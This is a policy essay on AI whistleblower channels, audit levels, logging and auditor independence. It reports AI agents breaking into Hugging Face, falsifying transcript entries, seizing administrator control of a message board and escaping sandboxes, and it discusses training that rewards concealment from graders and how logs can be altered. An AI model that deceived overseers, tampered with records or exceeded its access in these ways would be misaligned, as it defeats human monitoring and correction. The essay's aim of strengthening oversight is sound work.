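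The hearing was less useful for testing what anyone said. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk and none of them could. Anthropic had sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, so the companies' most obvious expert on red teaming was speaking for one of the companies under scrutiny. A council without its own specialists would struggle to tell whether such an expert's answers were complete.

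Public attention still led to more requests than action. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that in late October twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep a pause on one of its models until independent oversight existed. Such a letter can embarrass a company but can't compel it to act. A month later, according to Mills (2026) in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, further reporting on safety alarms inside AI companies led top Democrats to demand new restrictions.

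### Reporting a danger without spreading it

Coxon could publish his warning because it contained nothing that would help an attacker. In Case A, the contractor's claim that a particular sandbox loaded an outside web page at a particular time is also fairly harmless, but the session log that proves it could help an attacker. The log records what the contractor was doing to a model without safeguards, possibly including a working attack, and may show a route through the company's network. If the contractor emails the log to a government office, everyone who handles the email can read it, and so can anyone who later breaks into the office's computers.

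A channel can avoid most of this by requiring less information. The contractor would state what happened, when, and on which system, then identify the log that proves it and who can open it. The log would stay at the company, and someone with the authority and skill to read it would go there. The company might alter the log before then, so the contractor could also submit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it won't match if the file is changed. A match shows only that the log hasn't changed since the contractor computed the code. A hash taken after the July incident wouldn't have revealed the entries that OpenAI's agents had already falsified.

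Sometimes the recipient has to see the method, for instance when the company denies that an attack works. Secure in-person reporting suits these cases. An official reads the material in a protected room, writes notes that leave out the method, and takes no copy away. American intelligence agencies have a comparable arrangement. A 1998 law lets their employees take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it on to the intelligence committees in Congress. The drawback of reporting in person is that at least one official would see the contractor's face.

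Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes as one way for countries to check that others are following shared rules. These programmes would accept a narrow range of reports and keep them from the public. They need no new technology, unlike most of the other methods in the paper, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

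Expert advice before disclosure helps people who aren't sure what they have seen. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, where Koch is managing director, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The insider and the service choose the experts together. The contractor in Case A could ask how serious it is for a sandbox holding a model without safeguards to have internet access, and any competent expert could answer. The employee in Case B would get less help, because whether training rewarded concealment depends on details the employee can't share.

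### Escrow

In an escrow system, a person deposits a report with a third party, who releases it only when another report matches it. Callisto, an American non-profit, matches reports this way for survivors of sexual assault, who may be more willing to act once they know that someone else has named the same person. At an AI company, two employees who separately reported missing test results could each learn that someone else had noticed the same problem.

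Escrow keeps some true reports from getting out. If it needs two matching reports, a report from a single witness is never released. Suppose instead that five people have noticed a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. Through an ordinary channel, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With the escrow, the chance of a release is only about 26%. Escrow would have to double each person's willingness to report, to 40%, to bring the chance of release back to about 66%. That could happen among people who are very afraid of standing alone, but nobody has shown it at AI companies.

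This makes escrow a poor choice for Case A, where the contractor may be the only person who knows and the connection needs to be closed today. It would suit Case B better, since several people probably worked on the training run and the report will keep misleading people for months. The system should match reports on details such as the model's name and the dates of the run. It shouldn't store attack methods, because a database of working attacks on every major AI model would be a very attractive target for thieves.

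### What thirty earlier cases suggest

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied how whistleblowers in other fields behaved. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020, and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching a typical case. They gave a range where the evidence was incomplete. For example, "57-67%" for retaliation means it definitely happened in 17 cases and may have happened in three more.

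Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Fear that nobody would act held back at least 40% of them, about as many as feared retaliation. A company or government that wants more warnings may therefore gain as much from visibly dealing with the warnings it gets as from promising protection.

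This sample of famous cases makes internal reporting look worse than it is, because an employee whose manager fixes a reported fault doesn't end up on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample includes only people who succeeded in getting their warning out, and they partly compensate by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent. Earlier research that didn't rely on famous cases also found that people moved from internal to external reporting. None of the 30 cases dates from after 2020, so the sample provides little evidence about people who work with today's AI models.

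In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC, the regulator responsible for finding such fraud. The employees' share is much lower than the 40% that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers, probably because the two figures cover different sorts of fraud. No single group exposed most of the frauds, and reporters and industry regulators found many that employees hadn't reported.

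### How much anonymity helps

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified: Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept. The source of the Panama Papers, which revealed the widespread use of offshore companies, has never been identified. The number who tried is low mostly because of the sampling, since an unnamed person is less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker also suspect that stress affected people's judgement. They cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half of whom had stress-related health problems.

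Anonymity is harder to keep inside an AI company than in a bank with 40,000 employees. If three people had access to a training run, a report that describes it in detail has three possible authors. Leaving out the details protects the author but gives the investigator less to check. An employee can lower the risk of being identified by waiting until more people have seen the records, though waiting is a bad idea if the danger is immediate. Routine outside inspections could also help conceal the source of a report.

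Staying anonymous can also weaken a later retaliation claim, because a company can more easily deny that it knew who made the report. Beri and Baker note that some people go public because any punishment is then easier to recognise. They still recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports, either through a lawyer or on a secure website. Using a lawyer seems better for anyone who can afford one or find one willing to work for free, because the person can answer questions and reveal their name later if they need to.

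### Paying for warnings

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to figures cited by Beri and Baker. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, which understates the odds because two people sent about 14,000 of the tips. The awards totalled about $255 million, an average of more than $5 million each.

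The totals don't show how many of these people would have come forward without an award. Dyck and colleagues offer better evidence by comparing health care with other industries. The federal False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, and it applies especially often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Awards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in many other ways.

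Money was seldom the main motive in Beri and Baker's cases. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral reasons and 27% had financial ones, but only four had used a legal process that could have paid them. Some people worry that payment would weaken the moral motive, and a review that Beri and Baker cite found conflicting experimental evidence on whether it does. Beri and Baker conclude that awards are worth having, and suggest a higher percentage for AI because whistleblowers may be giving up very lucrative careers. They also want the office to have enough staff. The SEC has had 30 to 50 people handling tens of thousands of tips a year.

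New York City is considering one of Menin's bills that would similarly give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Straits Times. Whether this would persuade anyone to report depends on the size of the fines. SB 53 offers no award, but at the SEC's top rate of 30%, an award from its maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than the median engineer at Anthropic earns in a year. The hypothetical engineer who lost $3.12 million when her company fired her would recover that much from a 30% award only if the company paid a fine of at least $10.4 million.

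A percentage reward also pays nothing when there is no fine. In Case A the company has broken no law, so the contractor would earn nothing for a warning that might prevent a break-in, but could earn a great deal by waiting until the open connection had caused one. People who report early, when a warning is most useful, would earn the least. The SEC's system works reasonably well for fraud because the fraud has usually already happened and made someone money that the regulator can take back. Most unsafe tests don't make a measurable profit.

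A fixed payment would fit better. Software companies already pay outsiders "bug bounties" for finding security flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. An AI company or a regulator could similarly pay, say, $50,000 for a confirmed report of an open sandbox. That would mean a lot to a contract red-teamer but very little to a senior engineer with millions in equity, who would still depend on protection from retaliation.

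Any reward scheme would have to specify whether red-teamers can claim. Beri and Baker suggest that people who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, perhaps shouldn't qualify on the same terms as everyone else. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude many of the people most likely to notice an unsafe test. It would make more sense to pay red-teamers only for problems they had already raised with the company and it had failed to fix. The engineers who build the sandboxes should get nothing for reporting their own mistakes. Otherwise, one of them could leave a connection open and split the $50,000 with a friend who reported it.

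## What outside assessors can verify

An outside assessor could find the open sandbox in Case A without an insider's report, but whether that happens depends on what the assessor was hired to do. "Audit" can refer to at least four jobs: testing a model, reviewing a developer's risk report, checking whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and investigating an incident. A model could do very well in testing even if its developer's sandboxes were open to the internet.

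### Four jobs that people call audits

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. This finding is useful for understanding the model, but it provides almost no information about how OpenAI runs its own tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

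Testing a finished model can sometimes reveal a consequence of bad practice. The model in Case B, for example, might hide its plans from an assessor as well as from its developer. But the assessor would have to catch it doing so, and even then couldn't tell whether the training had caused the behaviour.

Someone who reviews a risk report checks the developer's argument. In May 2026, METR published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists some of the material METR had: a version of the report with five passages that the public couldn't read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is enough to find a flaw in an argument. In Case B, a reviewer who asked whether the automated grader could read the model's reasoning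 might get an honest answer and uncover the problem. Questions would help much less in Case A, because the company sincerely believes that its sandbox is sealed and would say so.

In a compliance review, an assessor checks whether a company follows its safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the assessor judges whether the framework is good enough. A company with a vague framework could comply with it fully and still run dangerous tests.

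Compliance reviews also vary widely in depth. The most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only information about how the company is meant to work, such as published documents and organisation charts. The most thorough adds internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code. Only something close to the thorough version would help in Case A. To check a promise such as "models without safeguards run only in sealed sandboxes", the assessor would choose some sandboxes and try to load a web page from each. Of the four jobs, compliance review is the most likely to find an open connection before a model uses it.

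Incident investigations can go deepest. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR set out what a full investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see what difference it makes. This could take weeks or months. Such an investigation could expose almost any unsafe practice connected to the incident, including a training error like the one in Case B.

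But it can't start until somebody notices that something has gone wrong. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and Anthropic overlooked one of its models' break-ins for months.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two assessors doing the same job may deserve very different amounts of trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not it is favorable, so an auditor could conclude with a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

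| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about its own practices |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | Months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
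| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs throughout the company and inspections of its hardware | Continuous | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

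The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for adversarial testing. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities and obvious failures of safeguards, but can't detect a gap between what a company's documents describe and what its staff do. All three invented cases involve such a gap. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations, reads records of release decisions, and asks staff how those decisions are really made. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, at least in the areas the auditor samples. An AAL-2 audit wouldn't reliably expose long-running concealment.

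Very rough estimates put the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws wrong conclusions about the company from accurate findings about one part of it. An auditor might study the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined, or test a model with one set of tools and filters while the company deploys it with another. Two components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and a company with a well-defended public service may guard its research computers badly. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first of these errors. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even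 a flawless audit of its products could have missed that model.

### Resisting deception

At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company may be lying and has plenty of money to make the deception convincing. Brundage and colleagues connect this level with arms control and think it might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

An auditor who starts from that assumption can't trust a log just because the company's software produced it. The logging tools have to be open to inspection, with mathematical proofs that they work as described. The chips must attest to what they are running, and inspectors take samples apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams work separately and share no tools or suppliers, so that compromising one team doesn't compromise the others. Inspectors arrive at short notice, and insiders can earn a bounty for revealing computing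 power that the company left out of its accounts. Other specialists red-team the verification system itself.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, and AAL-3 very difficult at best. Neither seems necessary to detect most of the failures that came to light in 2026. Anthropic didn't know that its test environments were open, so it wasn't concealing the fault, and a competent AAL-2 auditor could have found it by trying the connections. The higher levels matter if the omission in Case C was deliberate and the people responsible for it also control the records.

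### Where current practice stands

Brundage and colleagues judged that no one had got beyond AAL-1 by the end of 2025. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and its May review of Anthropic's later risk report seem to be at that level too. METR's Frontier Risk Report was broader because it examined how companies use AI agents internally, but it covered only one month.

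The arrangements that began in autumn 2026 go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

Two of OpenAI's pilots bear directly on adversarial testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. This team would have a fair chance of noticing the problem in Case B. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of the company's own alignment evaluations.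 This review is closer to Case C, though a reviewer can judge only the evaluations OpenAI makes available.

These pilots look like early attempts at AAL-2 in duration and method, each confined to part of the company. They fall well short of AAL-3, under which the auditor can examine anything. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but agreed that the pilots didn't meet Altman's pledge. Even employee-level access might not amount to AAL-3, since few employees can demand to see any record they want.

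METR's work at Anthropic is probably the nearest thing to a full AAL-2 audit, and the first results show a difficulty that the scale doesn't capture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of what the assessors know. More access gave the assessors better evidence, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

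### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best public example of how an outside assessment works, because the investigators described their method and its faults in detail. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The agreed period under review was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven questions to answer, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they concealed it, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed.

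OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and asked for more as they went. By the second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to its author. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the investigators ran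 the test again, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them and matched six more to an agent. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

This check was probably the best part of the investigation. Without it, the investigators could have written a confident report that covered less than a third of the activity. They also learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified entries in the transcripts, and they eventually found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. They would have missed it if the investigation had ended on schedule.

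Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages. It was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and accounted for about 5% of the agents.

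Sol wasn't a very good analyst. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking label, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no instance of Sol lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been more independent, though OpenAI might well have refused to let a rival's model process its confidential transcripts.

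The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers still can't see what OpenAI removed, such as details of how it trained the research model, but the statement lets them know that the investigators saw the original and where the important gaps are.

### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign of redaction.

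They also couldn't rule out that agents had deleted messages from the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it.

Under the agreed scope, the investigators didn't examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how badly the agents had compromised its systems, or how good its planned fixes were.

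Online critics thought the team was far too small for such a large incident, and that the dates conveniently left out the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. They also objected to the narrow list of questions and the use of an implicated model as an analyst. Some argued that the investigation wasn't independent because OpenAI controlled access and could redact the text.

OpenAI partly answered the complaint about resources by inviting the team back twice and giving it much more data. The complaint about scope is stronger, because the agreement excluded the question of how well OpenAI's barriers worked and most of the evidence on whether staff missed earlier warnings. Anyone judging whether OpenAI tests its models safely would need to know both.

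The report still revealed some unsafe practice in passing. OpenAI let the supposedly isolated agents install software through a shared repository that didn't hide one user's activity from another, which is how the agents found one another. An estimated 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs were also impossible to attack in the intended way. An assessor could have discovered both facts before the test began.

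### What a sample can show

Wijk and colleagues read transcripts of OpenAI's tests that a search had selected, rather than a random sample. This makes sense when investigators already know what happened and roughly where. An assessor looking for problems that nobody has noticed doesn't know what to search for and may have to choose runs at random.

Suppose a developer has made a very large number of test runs, and a share *p* of them went wrong in a way a reader would recognise. If an assessor reads *n* runs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one that went wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

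If 0.1% of the runs are bad, an assessor who reads 1,300 of them has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.999¹³⁰⁰) of finding at least one bad run. If only 0.01% are bad, the chance drops to about 12%, and the assessor would have to read about 30,000 runs to raise it to 95%.

Real failures can be even rarer. Anthropic found three break-ins in July 2026 by searching all 141,006 test runs. If the break-ins involved six runs, a random sample of 1,300 would have had only about a 5% chance of including any of those six.

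The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every bad run. If the reader notices only half of them, the 73% chance falls to 48%. Assessors can use AI to read far more runs than people could, but they may miss more of what each run contains. When Wijk and colleagues ran scans for falsified entries, the scans missed several cases that they knew about from other evidence.

An assessor can find rare failures by reading more records, but this doesn't reveal records missing from the file. In the earlier example of selective reporting, the developer left out 30 of its 1,000 runs, all of them successful attacks. The embedded assessor in Case C could read all 970 remaining records without seeing any of the missing 30. A random sample wouldn't help either, because it would represent only the records the developer chose to include. Altered records cause the same problem, since an assessor who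 picks one will see what looks like an ordinary run.

Without better records, the assessor's best option is to repeat some of the attacks. The file implies that about 1% succeed, but the true rate is 4%. In 200 new attempts, the assessor would expect about two successes if the file were accurate and eight at the true rate. Six or more successes would be good grounds for suspicion, because that result would occur about 81% of the time at the true rate but only about 2% of the time if the file were accurate.

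It wouldn't be proof, because the assessor's team might be better at attacking models than the company's was, or the company might have changed the safeguards in the meantime. Repeating a test also wouldn't help in Case A if someone closed the connection the day before the assessor arrived.

### A register, retained logs and tamper-evident storage

Case C would be far easier if the assessor knew how many runs there should be. A developer could provide that number by recording each test in a register before starting it. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason, so that a trial with a disappointing result can't be hidden.

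An entry would give the model version, the purpose of the test, and the number of runs planned, along with whether the safeguards were on and whether the sandbox had internet access. The team would number each run and afterwards add the result or a reason for discarding the run. The assessor in Case C would then see 1,000 numbers and 970 results, and could ask about the other 30 at the start of the assessment.

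There may be an innocent reason for discarding a test run. Perhaps the attacks targeted an old version of the safeguards, or the software crashed halfway through. With a register, somebody has to give that reason when they discard the run, before an assessor asks. This seems a small burden if the software that launches tests also creates the entries. But if researchers had to fill in a form before every quick experiment, they would soon stop doing it.

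A dishonest team could still run tests outside the register. Brundage and colleagues suggest exposing undisclosed activity through compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's computing power is used for. This works best for big training runs. Thirty red-team conversations would use too little computing power to be noticed. To find those, the assessor would do better to compare the register with the logs of the servers that run the model, because every attack has to send its requests to some copy of the model.

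The comparison is possible only if the company still has the logs. Anthropic didn't discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so a policy of deleting test logs after six months could have destroyed the evidence. The logs also need to be detailed enough. OpenAI's transcripts didn't show when individual actions happened, and the company told Wijk and colleagues that it couldn't reconstruct the times in the period available. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times from clues, such as moments when an agent checked the clock. When they tested this method against known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but one estimate was wrong by roughly nine hours. They also calculated that resets of the agents' working environments had erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents joined the board.

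Retained logs are also a security risk because they may contain working attacks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that were caused through third parties. The register can omit the attack methods, so an assessor could take a copy of it while the full logs stay on the company's premises.

Tamper-evident storage makes later changes to records detectable. One common design uses cryptographic hashes like the one the contractor in Case A could submit with a report. Each new log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash. If the company sends the assessor the latest hash every evening, the assessor can detect even that, because the recomputed hash will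 differ from the one the assessor already holds.

A hash chain protects a record only once the record enters it. OpenAI's agents often edited the logs inside their own working environments, but this didn't change the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those elsewhere. When agents falsified the output of a command, however, the transcripts recorded the false version, and a hash chain would have preserved it. The remedy is to record the same event from a second place that the model can't reach. In Case A, for instance, the company's network equipment could log the request for the outside web page regardless of what the sandbox reported.

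Brundage and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs throughout a company's infrastructure only at AAL-4, but a developer could use them for its adversarial tests much sooner. They also suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Under that rule, a company that can't produce 30 numbered runs would have to explain their absence or accept a worse finding.

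Better records would help least in Case B. The register could show that the automated grader read the model's reasoning, and the logs could contain every run in which the model broke a rule and concealed it. Even if these records were complete and unaltered, the assessor would still need the expertise to recognise that the training had rewarded concealment.

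## What makes an assessor independent

An assessor with the expertise to recognise the problem in Case B must also be free to report it. Almost every outside assessor is independent in some sense, but the word covers at least six separate questions:

- Who appoints the assessor?
- Who pays for the work?
- Who decides what the assessor can examine?
- Who can end the work early?
- Who controls publication?
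- Where do the assessor's staff come from, and where do they go next?

### Passing one test and failing another

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is largely independent of OpenAI financially in its six-week pilot at the company. It takes no money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. But OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. Transluce can at least publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

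METR's Frontier Risk Report had a different weakness. The four companies that took part had no right to approve the public report, but METR let any participant leave silently before approving the use of its private information. A fifth company could have dropped out without readers knowing.

METR said it offered this because its work depends on good relations with the companies, which also made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Even when no money is involved, the need for access can influence an assessor much as a fee would, because an assessor who loses access can't do the work.

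Control over publication has changed a lot in a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that payment never depends on an assessment's results, which is a real protection. But at that time OpenAI also reviewed and approved what its assessors published, and its sample contract terms treated both the assessor's work and the terms of the contract as OpenAI's confidential information. If the assessor in Case C had worked under that contract and confirmed that the company had left successful attacks out of the file, the assessor would have been paid in full but would have needed the company's permission to tell anyone.

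The question about staff concerns their personal ties to the developer. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to do the same under similar rules. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

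The point about revocation seems right. The social ties are a fair worry, but METR's record suggests they have not made it timid. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It objected to a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the company. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. An assessor too close to the company would have been more likely to agree without raising these objections.

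Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, raises a different concern about where staff go next. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which can be useful without being much of a check on the company.

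### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required many polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid the private firm that measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator, so a firm that reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

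Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of being paid by the plant. Engineers from independent technical institutions repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The engineers took measurements at plants under the old rules too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions in both groups.

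Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't.

Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. This strongly suggests that the incentives caused the change, since the firms and their equipment were the same.

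By the end, plants under the new rules also emitted less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured. A standard deviation measures how much plants differ from one another, so this is a modest change for a typical plant. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

Because auditors faced all the new rules at once, the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the repeat measurements, or the other way round. The regulator later adopted random assignment for the whole scheme.

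Perhaps the most useful finding for AI is that Gujarat's audits under the old system were close to worthless even though they were compulsory. A law that requires AI companies to hire auditors, but lets the companies choose and pay them, could easily produce the same result.

The common pool should transfer well to software. AI companies could pay a levy to a body that hires the assessors. Random assignment is harder, because it needs a supply of roughly interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could measure chimney emissions. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, and a company might reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen assessor access to its source code.

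Repeat measurements work for some adversarial tests, such as attacks on safeguards. But particulates have a legal limit and a standard measurement method, while two competent assessors could examine the training run in Case B and disagree about whether it had taught the model to conceal anything. Their disagreement wouldn't show that either was dishonest.

AI auditors are also less likely to invent numbers and more likely to accept a narrow scope or soft wording, which are much harder to catch by repeating a measurement. A regulator could order the plants in Gujarat to close, while an AI company that gets a bad assessment mostly risks embarrassment, so there is less reason to expect better reporting to change what the company does.

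### A bank examiner at Goldman Sachs

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners are more independent than METR. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, pay their salaries directly or have the power to send them away. American law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of examining it. The examiners' main weakness is that their findings are confidential, so the public rarely sees them.

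Even so, an examiner can come under pressure. In October 2011 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, hired the lawyer Carmen Segarra to examine legal compliance at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in May 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings. In one, a senior colleague urged her to drop the view that Goldman had no such policy.

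The New York Fed rejected her account and said it had dismissed her over her performance. Her colleague could also reasonably think that "no policy" overstated the problem, since Goldman had some written rules on conflicts, and that a weaker criticism would be easier to defend. William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, told a Senate hearing that a bank supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. That is a serious defence of a cooperative style, because people tend to show more to an inspector who is helping them fix things.

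A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 without settling who was right, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal. The statute she relied on protected only reports of violations of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance was neither. An AI employee who reports a breach of an industry norm could lose for a similar reason.

Some earlier evidence supported her account. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff were too deferential to banks and reluctant to speak up inside their own organisation.

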